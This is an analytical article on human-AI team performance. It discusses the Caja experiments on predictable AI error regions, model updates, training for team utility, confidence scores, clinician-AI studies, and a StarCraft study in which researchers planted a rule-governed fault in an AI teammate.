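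Probability matching doesn't explain the two-sided result. A player who knew the region and matched probabilities on both sides of it would choose the action the rule favors 85% of the time, and the action that turned out to be right about 75% of the time. Even someone who knew nothing about the region and overrode Marvin at random, at a rate equal to Marvin's overall error rate, would be right between 59% and 76% of the time. Workers who stayed near 50% were overriding Marvin more often than matching would suggest.

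A better explanation is that every error in the one-sided conditions comes from inside the region, so a player who discards the features that differ between errors never discards part of the rule. Exceptions slow her down, because she can no longer conclude from a right answer that an object is outside the region, but they never make this method give a false result.

Two-sided errors can mislead a player who looks for the rule by comparing errors and dropping the features that differ. With a region of 20%, about 12 of Marvin's 29 errors come from outside it, so two errors chosen at random both come from inside only about a third of the time. If the rule is "small and circle" and Marvin errs on a small red circle and then on a large red square, the player will discard both parts of the rule and keep "red", which is irrelevant.

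A player who finds the rule also has to keep believing it. With a region of 20% and complete feedback, Marvin would contradict the true rule about three times in 100 rounds in the (0, 0.85) condition, six times in (0, 0.7), and 15 times, or about once every seven rounds, in the two-sided condition. A player who expects no exceptions, and abandons a rule when she finds one, would soon give up the correct rule.

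Players could still have had enough information to learn the rule. If the region held 20% of the objects and players saw every outcome, Marvin would be wrong about each kind of object inside the region roughly eight or nine times in ten appearances, and about each kind outside it roughly twice in 13. Someone keeping a tally of the eight kinds would see the difference well before the end. The written summary of past errors that Bansal and colleagues suggested for complex rules might help even more with simple rules that have exceptions, because players could compare error rates instead of reacting to the latest surprise. But if accuracy was held at 80%, objects inside the region would be so rare that the tally would take much longer to become useful.

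### What a player learns after overriding

To keep a tally, the player also has to find out whether Marvin was right each time, and she may not. She earns nothing for computing whether he was right or wrong, so she can't learn from her payment which he was. Computing does produce the correct label, and if the game displays it, an attentive player can compare it with Marvin's recommendation. But Bansal and colleagues report only that the player receives feedback "based on her final decision". The feedback in Caja may therefore be incomplete, especially for players who often override Marvin.

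If overriding hides the outcome, what the player learns depends on what she chooses, which psychologists call selective feedback. A player who wrongly trusts Marvin on some kind of object keeps losing 16 cents, which gives her good reason to change her mind, but one who wrongly distrusts him stops accepting his answers and never sees that most of them are right. Researchers call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, or on a cold one either. People may even take the absence of bad results as confirmation that they were right to avoid something.

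Selective feedback would make one-sided errors easier to handle. A player who has found the right rule overrides Marvin every time inside the region, so she never learns that some of the answers there were correct. Outside the region she accepts every answer, and Marvin is always right, so she sees no exceptions to the rule.

In the two-sided condition, the exceptions that matter fall outside the region, where a player following the right rule accepts Marvin's answers. With a region of 20%, she would lose 16 cents there about 12 times during the game. Each loss might persuade her to stop trusting Marvin on that kind of object, and once she stopped, she would get no evidence to change her mind. This would produce the heavy overriding that the 50% figure implies, and would explain why two-sided errors had such a different effect from one-sided ones. But it remains a hypothesis until someone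 checks what players saw after clicking "compute", or compares games that reveal Marvin's accuracy after an override with games that don't.

The same experiment could separate knowledge from motivation. Before each choice, researchers could ask players how likely Marvin is to be right and pay them a little for accurate estimates. A player who had learned the rule but disliked the gamble would give accurate estimates and still compute. Researchers could also raise the payment for accepting a right answer in the two-sided condition from 4 to about 7.5 cents. Accepting outside the region would then earn about 4 cents on average, as it does in the one-sided conditions, while accepting inside it would still lose about 12.5 cents. If players still chose at around 50%, weak incentives could no longer be the main explanation.

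### Choosing between two classifiers

Bansal and colleagues recommend that developers make an AI's errors as consistent as possible. Between two classifiers of about equal accuracy, they would choose the one whose errors follow the rule more consistently. If the more predictable classifier is slightly less accurate, they would compare the accuracy lost with the mistakes users would avoid.

Part of the case for this advice holds even if players already know the rule. Suppose Marvin is right 80% of the time, with two-sided errors at the rates used in the experiment. A player who knows the rule from the start can expect only 93 cents. Suppose another Marvin is right about only 23 objects in 100, but his errors always follow a simple rule. A player who knows that rule accepts the 23 right answers, computes the other 77 and earns 92 cents.

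The example is extreme because computing in Caja never loses money, however often the player does it. In a clinic, overriding 77 predictions in 100 would take much of the doctor's time, and she might decide the classifier wasn't worth having. But scattered errors would still be a problem there. When a classifier fails only on a recognisable group of patients, she can concentrate on them and accept the other predictions without checking. Once it also fails unpredictably on other patients, she has to accept some harmful mistakes or spend time checking predictions that turn out to be right.

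## A more accurate update that lowered the team's score, and why that can happen

A developer can also change an AI after people have learned to work with it. Bansal and colleagues tested such a change in Caja games of 150 rounds. Marvin judged 80% of the objects correctly until round 75, when an update raised his accuracy to 85%. The error rule stayed the same for one group of players and grew from two literals to three for the other two groups. One of those two groups got a compatible update, which only narrowed the old rule, so a Marvin who had failed on all blue squares might now fail only on small blue squares. The other got an incompatible update, which made Marvin fail on objects he had previously got right.

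Bansal and colleagues found that the compatible update raised the team's score. With the incompatible update, players earned less than they would have with no update, even though the new Marvin was more accurate than the old one. The researchers attribute this to players having to relearn the error boundary.

The researchers did not run the "no update" condition to the end. They extrapolated its score from earlier play, so its accuracy depends on how players would have gone on learning or tiring. The comparison between the two kinds of update doesn't have this problem. Both groups had an equally accurate Marvin with a new three-literal rule, and the players whose old knowledge still worked did better.

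The payoffs made it very hard for the incompatible update to raise the team's score. A player who knows the rule earns 3.2 cents per round with the old Marvin and 3.4 cents with the new one. Over the remaining 75 rounds, the update is worth at most 15 cents to her, and accepting one wrong answer costs her 16. The table shows what different players would earn in those rounds, assuming the mix of objects doesn't change and none of the errors after the incompatible update fall in the old error region.

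| Update | What the player does | Score over 75 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| None | Follows the old rule | 240 cents |
| Compatible | Keeps following the old rule | 240 cents |
| Compatible | Follows the new rule from the start | 255 cents |
| Incompatible | Keeps following the old rule | 15 cents |
| Incompatible | Follows the new rule after one false accept | 239 cents |
| Incompatible | Follows the new rule from the start | 255 cents |

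A player who doesn't notice a compatible update loses nothing, but one who doesn't notice an incompatible update loses almost everything she would have earned. She loses money to relearning only once, though, while the gain from higher accuracy continues. That gain is 0.2 cents per round, so she needs 80 rounds to earn back each false accept. If she makes five of them before she finds the new rule, she comes out ahead after about 400 rounds. The experiment is good evidence that an update can hurt a team for a while, but the game was too short to show whether the harm would last.

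*Creating better AI partners* (2019), the Microsoft researchers' summary for general readers, gives the example of a doctor who has found a diagnostic model most helpful with her older patients. An update raises the model's accuracy from 95% to 98% but adds errors on those patients. Suppose she accepts its results for older patients without checking, and catches every error on the others. If none of the old model's 50 errors in 1,000 cases involved older patients, she caught them all. If the new model's 20 errors all involve older patients, she accepts 20 wrong answers.

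Ordinary retraining can produce many new errors of this kind. Bansal and colleagues define a compatibility score as the share of the old classifier's right answers that the new one also gets right. They trained classifiers to predict reoffending, loan defaults and deaths in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The new classifiers ranked cases by risk better than the old ones in all six comparisons, but the compatibility scores were only 0.40 to 0.76.

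The lowest score means that the new classifier was wrong about 60% of the cases the old one had got right. Even if the new one corrected all of the old one's mistakes, it could be more accurate overall only if the old one had been right less than 62.5% of the time. The researchers measured how well the classifiers ranked cases, which can improve while accuracy falls, so some of these updates may not have been more accurate in the sense that Marvin's was. They also propose a training method that penalises new errors.

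### Accuracy and predictability in one formula

The update experiment mixes two things, the value of a predictable AI and the cost of unlearning an old one. To separate them, consider a person whose habits are already settled. Let A be the AI's accuracy, s the share of its errors that she catches by overriding, and v the share of its right answers that she wrongly overrides. A right final answer earns G and a wrong one loses L. When she overrides, she does the task herself, gets it right with probability q, and spends effort worth e. An override is therefore worth, on average,

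w = qG − (1 − q)L − e.

The team's average score per object is then

S = [AG − (1 − A)L] + (1 − A)s(L + w) − Av(G − w).

The first part is what she would earn by accepting everything. The second is what she gains by catching errors, and the third is what she loses through false overrides. In Caja, G is 4 cents, L is 16, q is 1 and e is 4, so w is zero and the formula becomes

S = (20A − 16) + 16(1 − A)s − 4Av.

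For someone who accepts every AI recommendation, each percentage point of accuracy is worth 0.2 cents per object. A 90% accurate AI whose errors nobody can foresee earns her 2.0 cents per object. An 85% accurate AI earns her only 1.0 cent if she accepts everything, but 3.4 cents if its errors fall in a region she has learned and she catches them all. If she never overrides a correct recommendation, the less accurate AI earns her more once she catches about 42% of its errors.

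She earns the 2.0 cents only if she accepts every answer from the 90% AI, as she should. People who keep looking for a pattern in errors that have none will do worse. If she overrides half of the answers at random, she earns 1.0 cent, no more than someone who had learned nothing about the 85% AI would earn with it.

As AIs improve, predictable errors make up for less lost accuracy, at least with these payoffs. If the user knows the error region perfectly, an AI with predictable errors needs to be right only 50% of the time to match a 90% accurate AI with unforeseeable ones. It must be right 75% of the time to match one that is 95% accurate, and 95% of the time to match one that is 99% accurate. A developer choosing between two very accurate systems can therefore give up much less accuracy for predictability.

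*Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2020) also shows formally that a team can do better with a less accurate classifier. The difficulty in practice is that s starts near zero for a new user and rises only as she sees the AI fail. She may need to see fewer failures if someone tells her what the errors look like. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023), people who saw such descriptions relied more on the AI when it was more accurate than they were, and overrode more of its systematic errors.

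### False overrides

An 85% accurate AI gives more than five right answers for every wrong one, so a small rate of false overrides can cancel the benefit of catching many errors. The next table gives the share of errors the user must catch for this AI to beat the 90% accurate one in Caja.

| Right answers she wrongly overrides | Errors she must catch |
|---|---|
| None | 42% |
| 10% | 56% |
| 20% | 70% |
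| 30% | 84% |
| 40% | 98% |

Above about 41%, she can't make up the difference even by catching every error. Overriding more often therefore can't replace knowing where the errors are. If she overrides at random, she rejects the same share of right answers as wrong ones, and her score with this AI falls as that share rises.

False overrides can do much more damage outside Caja. A player who overrides a right answer in the game still ends up with the right answer and only wastes effort, but a doctor who overrides a right diagnosis may replace it with a wrong one.

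*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) analyses this problem by counting right and wrong answers, without considering payoffs or effort. A team is more accurate than its AI only if the cases where the AI is wrong and the team is right outnumber those where the AI is right and the team is wrong. The same condition, applied to the person's answers, must hold for the team to be more accurate than the person. Both conditions follow directly from the definition of accuracy. The paper applies them to seven medical studies in which clinicians gave their own diagnosis, saw the AI's, and then made a final decision. In three of the seven, the team outperformed both the clinicians and the AI.

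Two of the studies show why the share of errors caught is not enough. The percentages below come from the counts that Campagner and colleagues published.

| | Knee MRI scans | Colorectal endoscopy |
|---|---|---|
| AI's accuracy | 80% | 73% |
| Clinicians' accuracy without the AI | 76% | 77% |
| AI's wrong answers that ended up right | 203 of 306 (66%) | 1,199 of 2,865 (42%) |
| AI's right answers that ended up wrong | 249 of 1,242 (20%) | 424 of 7,715 (5%) |
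| Final accuracy | 77% | 80% |

The radiologists reading knee scans corrected a much larger share of the AI's errors than the endoscopists did, yet their final decisions were less accurate than the AI alone. The AI was right four times as often as it was wrong, and the radiologists made the wrong decision in a fifth of the cases where it was right.

In the four studies where the team did no better than its best member, teams lost more by sticking to clinicians' wrong diagnoses than by deferring to a wrong AI. Clinicians who had been wrong when the AI was right kept their own answer 59% to 84% of the time, compared with only 23% in the colorectal study. Those who had been right when the AI was wrong kept theirs 85% to 91% of the time. These counts, from Campagner and colleagues, suggest a different cause from the "dominance trap" that the researchers suggest. The AI was more accurate than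 the clinicians in all four studies, and the researchers think a strong AI can discourage people from correcting it.

### Weak humans and cheap checks

The Caja player is never wrong when she computes. If she were right only 80% of the time for the same effort, each override would lose 4 cents on average. Even if she caught every error of the 85% accurate AI, she would then earn 2.8 cents per object instead of 3.4. She would have to catch 56% of its errors, instead of 42%, to earn more than she would with the more accurate AI. If she were right 60% of the time, she would have to catch 83%. If she were right less than about 53% of the time, she would earn more with the more accurate AI even if she caught every error of the other one, because she would replace too many of its wrong answers with wrong answers of her own.

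This calculation assumes that knowing an answer is wrong doesn't tell her the right one, which isn't true when there are only two possible answers. Marvin calls each object either "defective" or "not defective", so a player who is certain that Marvin is wrong knows the right answer, but the game makes her click "compute" anyway. Outside the game, a person who is poor at a two-answer task could gain a lot from an AI with predictable errors by reversing its answers in the error region. With many possible answers, as in diagnosing a rare disease, she would still have to find the right one.

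When checking takes little effort, a player can sometimes earn more by ignoring the AI. Suppose computing took effort worth 1 cent instead of 4, so that each override earned 3 cents. A player with the unpredictable 90% accurate AI would stop accepting its answers and compute everything, earning 3.0 cents per object. With the predictable AI, she could still earn 3.85 cents per object, but she would have to catch 70% of its errors to do better than computing everything.

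As checking takes even less effort, the advantage of the predictable AI shrinks towards zero, because it can only save her the effort of checking. A programmer whose thorough tests run in seconds has little need to know which kinds of code an AI gets wrong. But predictability can be worth more when checking takes moderate effort than when it takes a lot. For a player who knows the 85% accurate AI's error region perfectly, that AI's advantage over the 90% accurate one is 1.4 cents when the effort of computing is valued at 4 cents, and 1.7 cents when it is valued at 2.

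### When the person and the AI make the same mistakes

A person's overall accuracy can also be a poor guide to how well she will do on the cases the AI gets wrong. Suppose she and the AI are each right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, she is right on 80% of the cases the AI gets wrong. If their errors have a correlation of 0.4, she is right on only 48% of those cases, and with a correlation of 0.8, only 16%. So even if she knows exactly where the AI fails, she may be unable to do better there.

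Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, claim a stricter limit. They study rules that combine two partners' answers and confidence ratings into one team answer. They argue that once the correlation between the partners' errors reaches a threshold, no such rule can make the team complementary, meaning right more often than either partner. For equally accurate partners, they put this threshold at roughly the partners' accuracy. Two radiologists who are each right 75% of the time, with an error correlation of 0.8, would then probably gain no accuracy by combining their diagnoses.

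There are good reasons to doubt this threshold. Guo and colleagues derive the approximation for partners who do little better than guessing, but apply it to partners who are right 75% or 80% of the time. At 80%, the formula it approximates gives a threshold of 3.2, but no correlation can exceed 1. They also write that nearly perfect partners need almost uncorrelated errors, but their approximation puts the threshold for such partners close to 1.

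Their proof sketch implies yet another answer, that equally accurate partners stop gaining from teaming up only as the correlation approaches 1, when confidence no longer helps identify which partner is right in a disagreement.

Correlated errors reduce how much a team can gain by choosing between the two partners' answers, but they don't make a gain impossible. If both partners are right 80% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, at least one of them is right in 83.2% of cases, so choosing between their answers can add at most 3.2 percentage points to their accuracy. With a correlation of 0.4, it can add up to 9.6 points.

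Guo and colleagues' data are compatible with this simpler limit. Pairs below their threshold gained 4.2% on average, and pairs above it gained 0.3%, which is not clearly different from zero. But they report 4,000 pairs in their main dataset, which they formed by matching each participant with each AI model. With 145 participants and 20 models, there can be only 2,900 pairs. Until someone explains the difference, the close fit between their theory and their data deserves little weight.

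Even a sound version of the theorem would not settle what happens in Caja. Guo and colleagues measure only accuracy, and no Caja team can be more accurate than a player who always computes. A predictable Marvin helps by saving her effort. Their rules use only the partners' answers and confidence ratings, while a Caja player also sees the object itself. If she knows that Marvin fails on blue squares, she has information that his answer and confidence rating may not contain. Guo and colleagues also exclude teams that reach new answers through discussion.

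### Comparing a less accurate AI with a more accurate one

Bansal and colleagues advise developers that giving up a little accuracy can help the team more than it hurts, but this is an inference from the 2019 experiments. The first two experiments compared different patterns of errors, and in the third, players had already learned one rule when the update changed it. None of them compared a less accurate Marvin with simple errors to a more accurate Marvin with complicated errors, using new players for each.

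In *Beyond Accuracy: How AI Metacognitive Sensitivity Improves AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Steyvers (2025) had 110 participants watch three-second animations of coloured dots and judge which colour was most common. An AI gave each participant an answer and a confidence score. The researchers varied both the AI's accuracy and its metacognitive sensitivity, which is how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Participants made better decisions when the AI's sensitivity was higher. In some cases, a less accurate AI with higher sensitivity helped them more than a more accurate AI with lower sensitivity.

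Their theory explains how this can happen. A person should override the AI whenever its confidence is so low that she is more likely to be right. Suppose she is right 60% of the time on her own. The AI is right 55% of the time, and a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one 90% of the time. If she followed this rule, she would override 85% of the AI's errors and 21% of its right answers, and would be right 73% of the time. With another AI that is right 65% of the time but whose confidence is unrelated to whether it is right, the best she could do is accept every answer and be right 65% of the time. If she had no ability of her own, though, she should always accept, and the more accurate AI would always be better.

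The result supports the general claim that a less accurate AI can be the better partner if people can tell when it is wrong. It is weaker evidence about error rules, because a confidence score helps the user judge each case, while a Caja player has to learn the pattern from her own mistakes. The groups must also have been fairly small, since the researchers divided 110 people among several conditions.

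An experiment in Caja could test the trade-off. One group of new players would work with a version of Marvin that is right about 90% of objects of every kind, and another with a version that is right about 85% overall and always wrong about small circles. Over 100 rounds, players in the second group should earn more if they accept at most eight of their Marvin's 15 wrong answers and override none of its right ones.

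## A classifier trained for the team's result instead of its own accuracy

A developer could also train a classifier for the team's score instead of choosing between finished ones. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues tried this in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, which required them to assume how the user would behave. Their assumed user sees each answer with a confidence score, such as 85%, and takes the score as the true chance that the answer is right. If the score is high enough, she accepts the answer. Otherwise she ignores the AI and solves the task herself.

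A right final answer earns 1, a wrong one costs β, and solving the task takes effort worth λ. When she solves a task herself, she is right with probability a, however hard the case. If the AI's confidence is c, accepting earns c − (1 − c)β on average and solving earns a − (1 − a)β − λ. Accepting is therefore at least as good when

c ≥ a − λ/(1 + β).

Caja fits this formula once its payoffs are divided by 4 cents. Accepting a right answer then earns 1 and accepting a wrong one loses 4, so β is 4. Computing is always right and earns nothing, so a and λ are both 1. The threshold is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8, which matches the break-even error rate of 20%.

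In most of their experiments, the researchers set β to 1, λ to 0.5 and a to 1. The user then accepts answers with at least 75% confidence, and would earn 0.5 per case by solving everything herself.

### What the training rewards

Developers usually train classifiers with log loss, a penalty that grows as the classifier gives the right answer a lower probability. Every case counts towards it, including those the user will solve anyway. Raising the classifier's confidence in a right answer from 55% to 65% reduces log loss but doesn't help a user who accepts only answers with confidence above 75%.

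Suppose a classifier has 95% confidence on 60 of 100 cases and 70% on the other 40, and is right as often as these scores imply. Its accuracy is 85%, and the team earns 0.74 per case. Another classifier has 95% confidence on 70 cases and 55% on the other 30. Its accuracy is only 83%, but the team earns 0.78 per case because the user can accept ten more answers.

To train for this, Bansal and colleagues replaced log loss with a formula for the team's expected utility. When the user solves a case herself, the formula gives a fixed (1 + β)a − β − λ. When she accepts the AI's answer, it gives (1 + β)h − β, where h is the probability the classifier assigned to the correct answer.

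The fixed amount makes the classifier hard to train. Training makes small changes that improve the score, but no small change helps on a case well below the threshold. An untrained classifier is unsure about most cases, so it never starts to improve. The researchers therefore trained a classifier for accuracy first and then retrained it for expected utility.

The experiments used four real datasets (two on different kinds of credit risk, one on reoffending and one on deaths in hospital) and two artificial ones, Moons and Scenario1. Scenario1 was designed to show the trade-off between accuracy and team utility. The table gives average results for logistic regression, a simple linear model, before and after retraining. Realised utility is what the imagined user would have earned from the actual answers.

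| Dataset | Accuracy | Expected utility | Realised utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| FICO credit risk | 72.9% → 48.2% | 0.487 → 0.500 | 0.575 → 0.500 |
| German credit | 75.4% → 73.9% | 0.529 → 0.529 | 0.594 → 0.575 |
| Reoffending | 66.9% → 49.9% | 0.485 → 0.500 | 0.520 → 0.500 |
| Deaths in hospital | 88.1% → 87.7% | 0.694 → 0.760 | 0.800 → 0.765 |
| Moons | 88.5% → 86.5% | 0.687 → 0.766 | 0.790 → 0.784 |
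| Scenario1 | 85.8% → 69.3% | 0.524 → 0.626 | 0.593 → 0.654 |

The researchers also trained a small neural network on each dataset. Expected utility rose in 10 of the 12 combinations of dataset and model, and accuracy fell in 11. But realised utility fell in nine, including all eight that used real data.

On the hospital data and Scenario1, the retrained linear classifier gave fewer answers below the confidence threshold and was less accurate on them. It gave more answers above the threshold, including a larger number of correct ones, though not necessarily a larger share. The researchers intended this change, since the classifier's accuracy only matters to this user when she accepts its answer.

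### Why the two measures disagree

Bansal and colleagues attribute the disagreement to a known difficulty in machine learning, that improving a model on one measure can make it worse on another. A more specific cause may be that their formula counts the classifier's uncertainty twice.

Suppose a classifier is 80% sure of its answers and is right 80% of the time. With the payoffs in the table, accepting these answers earns 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average. But the formula counts each right answer as 0.6 instead of 1 and each wrong one as −0.6 instead of −1, so the average is 0.36. That is less than the 0.5 for solving the task herself, so training would favour a classifier that discouraged the user from accepting these answers, even though she should accept them.

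Training would favour an overconfident classifier even more. If it claimed to be 100% sure of the same answers, the formula would give 0.6. In this example the accurate confidence score gives the lowest value, although the researchers write that expected utility encourages scores that match the true chance of being right.

The hospital results fit this explanation. The gap between expected and realised utility was 0.106 before retraining and 0.005 afterwards. When the user accepts many answers, the gap can be that small only if the classifier is nearly certain of most of them. Following the retrained classifier's scores gave the user a utility of 0.765, only 0.011 more than the 0.754 she would have got by accepting every answer. The retrained classifier seems to have been very sure about nearly every patient, which gave the user little warning of its errors.

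On the FICO and reoffending data, the retrained classifier was never confident enough for the user to accept its answers, so she solved everything herself, for a utility of 0.5. The researchers take this as a sign that an AI may not be worth deploying on such tasks. But the original classifiers had helped, with realised utilities of 0.575 on the FICO data and 0.520 on the reoffending data.

Realised utility rose in only three of the 12 combinations, all with artificial data. Even in those three, the user would have done better by ignoring the confidence scores and accepting every answer from the original, more accurate classifier. With the linear model on Scenario1, for example, this would have given a utility of 0.716, compared with 0.654 from following the retrained classifier. The original classifier's confidence scores were too low, and correcting them would have been simpler than giving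 up 16.5 points of accuracy.

A further test gives better evidence for training on the team's result. The researchers reduced each real dataset to its two most informative features and searched exhaustively for the linear classifier with the highest realised utility. On new cases, this classifier's utility was higher than that of the one trained with log loss by 0.068 on Scenario1 and 0.034 on Moons. On the real data, it was higher by 0.007 for predicting reoffending and 0.005 for predicting deaths in hospital, but slightly lower on both credit datasets. The published results of this search don't include accuracy, so we can't tell how much was lost to achieve the gains.

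The study shows that the trade-off can arise in trained classifiers, most clearly in a dataset designed to produce it. All the users were simulated and followed the confidence scores perfectly, so the study doesn't show whether people can take advantage of the trade-off. Bansal and colleagues call for experiments with people as the next step.

### Training for how people respond

In *Designing Behavior-Aware AI to Improve the Human-AI Team Performance* (2024), Mahmood, Lu and Yin object that real users aren't rational or equally accurate on every case. They base their method on the assumption that a user keeps her own answer when she is confident enough in it and otherwise takes the AI's, so the AI's accuracy matters only on the cases where she is unsure.

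If the developer knows the confidence threshold above which the user keeps her own answer, the best policy under this assumption is to train only on cases where her confidence is below it. If the developer doesn't know the threshold, he or she should weight each training case by the chance that the user would take the AI's answer. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 0% to 100%, a case on which the user is 90% confident gets a weight of 0.1, and one on which she is 60% confident gets 0.4.

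Mahmood and colleagues tested this in randomised experiments. People made significantly more accurate decisions with the retrained AI than with a standard one, and the improvement came mainly from cases where they were unsure of themselves. As evidence that training for the team can help real users, this is much better than a simulation. However, it concerns the users' own strengths and weaknesses, not how easily they can learn the AI's.

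An AI that concentrates on the cases where its user is weak may lose her trust by contradicting her on the others. Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026) assume in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* that the more often the AI contradicts her when she feels sure, the less often she follows it when she is unsure. Suppose that on the cases where she is unsure, she is right 60% of the time on her own and the AI is right 90% of the time. If the AI contradicts her on 10% of the cases where she is sure, and she then follows it on 90% of the unsure ones, she is right on 87% of the unsure ones. If it contradicts her on 30%, and she follows it on 70%, she is right on 81%.

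The researchers train one model to agree with the doctor and another to be accurate where she is unsure, and switch between them. They report up to 9% higher team accuracy than with a standard AI, even though each of the two models is less accurate than the standard one. The test used real data on people's accuracy and confidence, but simulated how they would respond to the advice. In the simulation, the doctor always keeps her answer when she feels sure, so agreeing with her doesn't lower the team's accuracy even when she is wrong, whereas a real doctor might have changed her mind if the AI had disagreed.

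### Whether a confidence score is enough

If Marvin displayed reliable confidence scores, a Caja player wouldn't need to learn Marvin's error region. She could compute whenever the score was below 80% and accept otherwise. Bansal's experiments on explanations offer some support for this. Teams that saw only the AI's answer and its confidence outperformed both the person alone and the AI alone on all three tasks.

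The better a confidence score separates right answers from wrong ones, the more it helps the user decide which answers to accept. A classifier that gives every answer a confidence of 80%, and is right 80% of the time, is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help the user make that decision. Li and Steyvers point out in *The Importance of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2025) that developers can often correct poor calibration after training, but usually have to change the model to improve the separation.

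Their mathematical model of confidence lets us estimate what such a score would be worth in Caja. The table assumes that Marvin is right on 80% of objects and that the player always makes the best use of Marvin's score.

| Chance that a right answer has a higher score than a wrong one | Wrong answers she overrides | Right answers she overrides | Team score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 64% | 36% | 93 cents |
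| 80% | 72% | 28% | 143 cents |
| 90% | 82% | 18% | 203 cents |
| 95% | 88% | 12% | 242 cents |
| 99% | 95% | 5% | 288 cents |

In the earlier example, a simple rule that she found only after seven false accepts earned 208 cents. At 90%, the score is worth about as much. The score helps from the first round, though, while the rule becomes more valuable the longer she plays.

The linear classifiers trained for accuracy in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* fell far short of this standard. On the hospital data, a user would have earned 0.762 by accepting every answer, 0.800 by following the confidence scores, and about 0.94 by knowing exactly which answers were wrong. Following the scores therefore gave her about a fifth of the possible gain. The share was similar on both credit datasets but only 6% on the reoffending data. Some errors are due to chance and nobody could foresee them,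 so a better mental model couldn't provide all of the remaining gain.

Li and Steyvers tested their theory on distorted photographs that people and several older image classifiers had labelled. A statistical rule chose between the person's answer and the AI's, so nobody had to interpret a confidence score. The combined answers were more accurate when the AI's confidence better distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones, but the effect was about half as large as the theory predicted. They also report the same impossible count of 4,000 pairs as Guo and colleagues, because they counted 200 participants instead of 145.

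The same researchers' experiment with coloured dots suggests that people can use such scores. Li and Steyvers also cite a 2025 experiment with language models in which explanations that conveyed the model's confidence helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. But users gain little from a good score if they override most high-confidence answers. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a 2025 review that found people rely on AI too little more often than too much, although this varied with the context.

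A confidence score also reflects only the information the AI has, so it may be misleadingly high for a patient who doesn't take her medicines, which her doctor knows but the AI doesn't. Bansal and colleagues give the example of Tesla drivers, who may learn to override Autopilot depending on the road, the weather and sun glare. A user who is given a good confidence score therefore has less to learn, but she still has to learn when the score is misleading.

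### Training for errors that people can learn

None of these training methods makes it easier to describe where the classifier errs. A classifier can be highly confident on most cases and still make errors that follow no rule a person could state. Bansal suggests adding the simplicity and consistency of errors to the training objective, or imposing them as constraints, and points to two techniques that might help. One uses decision trees to show developers where a model fails. The other penalises a model during training if imitating its predictions would take a large decision tree.

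A developer could combine the two by fitting a decision tree to the classifier's errors and penalising the tree's size. A decision tree sorts cases through a series of questions, such as "Is the patient young?" and then "Is her blood pressure low?", so a small tree gives a short rule. The tree would have to use only features the user can see. The developer would also have to fit it to cases held back from training, because a flexible classifier may make almost no errors on its training cases.

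Penalising size alone would backfire. If errors are scattered at random, no question helps to predict them, and the best tree is a single box marked "usually right". Nothing could be smaller, so the penalty would reward the least predictable errors. The developer would also have to penalise the errors that the tree fails to predict. A full objective might therefore be

team loss + μ × (size of the tree) + ν × (tree's mistakes in predicting errors),

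where μ and ν set how much simplicity and consistency matter. The team loss has to stay in the objective because a classifier that is wrong about everyone has perfectly simple and consistent errors.

This would be hard to optimise. A small change to the classifier usually leaves the tree unchanged but occasionally changes it abruptly, so ordinary training gets no signal about how to adjust the classifier. One workaround is to train a second network to estimate the tree's size from the classifier's parameters, and to use that estimate as the penalty. The developer would have to keep refitting the tree and retraining the second network as the classifier's errors changed.

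Simplicity and consistency can also conflict, as in the blood-test example, where the shorter rule had exceptions. Suppose Marvin makes 10 errors in 100 rounds, always on objects that fit a three-condition rule. A player who knows the rule earns 360 cents. If a simplified Marvin still makes 10 errors, but at random among 20 objects that fit a two-condition rule, she should override all 20, which earns her 320 cents. The simpler rule costs her 40 cents, so it is worthwhile only if it prevents at least three false accepts while she is learning.

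If the two-condition rule covered 50 objects instead, Marvin would be wrong about only 20% of them. Overriding Marvin on all 50 would earn her 200 cents, the same as accepting everything, so the rule would gain her nothing.

No published method appears to train a classifier for a simple or consistent error region and then test it with users. Bansal and colleagues describe their work as a first step in that direction, but it changes where the classifier is confident, not how easily a person could describe its errors. Their work on updates comes closer. Its penalty on new errors controls where errors fall, but it keeps the old error region even if that region was not simple.

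A developer can also leave the classifier unchanged and help the user find the pattern in its errors. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023) proposes learning rules in ordinary language that tell people when to ignore the AI, when to use its answer and when to combine it with their own judgement. People would learn the rules in training and could see the recommendations again while working. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* takes a similar approach and tests its descriptions with 225 people across three kinds of task. Such descriptions can help the user avoid some serious mistakes while she learns, but they can't make scattered errors predictable.

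## Rule-governed failures planted in richer tasks

Most Caja players learned a simple rule from experience within 100 rounds, but the game displayed every feature that mattered and gave them nothing else to do. Researchers have since planted rule-governed failures in busier tasks, including a computer war game and a simulated Mars landing.

### An AI teammate with a hidden fault

Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021) built the war game for a programme on explainable AI run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, and describe it in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*. Players defended a base in StarCraft II, a strategy game in which both sides move at the same time.

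The player had ten marines in two groups of five, and could command both groups or hand one to an AI. In each wave, three enemies called roaches appeared around the edges of the map. The wave ended when the player had killed all the roaches or lost all the marines and the base's supply depot. Each surviving marine earned 20 points and the depot's remaining health earned up to 100, so a perfect wave was worth 300. An earlier version of the scenario was too complicated to explain to a player in an hour, and Druce and colleagues don't make clear which version these details describe.

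A player who commands both groups has to divide her attention between them, so a good AI helps. But the researchers "poisoned" their AI to fail in about a third of the waves. Whenever certain conditions held, its marines stopped attacking and walked towards the enemy. Under one rule, the AI failed if an enemy was in the bottom left quarter of the map and the player had an odd number of marines.

The participants had already spent 50 to 100 hours playing StarCraft II. They played alone, then with the AI, and then with the AI again after studying explanations of its behaviour. Druce and colleagues found that players' scores and understanding of the AI did not improve significantly without the explanations. With them, both improved, and players became better at limiting their use of the AI to situations where it would do well. *CAMEL*, a summary by Charles River Analytics, which led the project,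 reports the same outcome without numbers.

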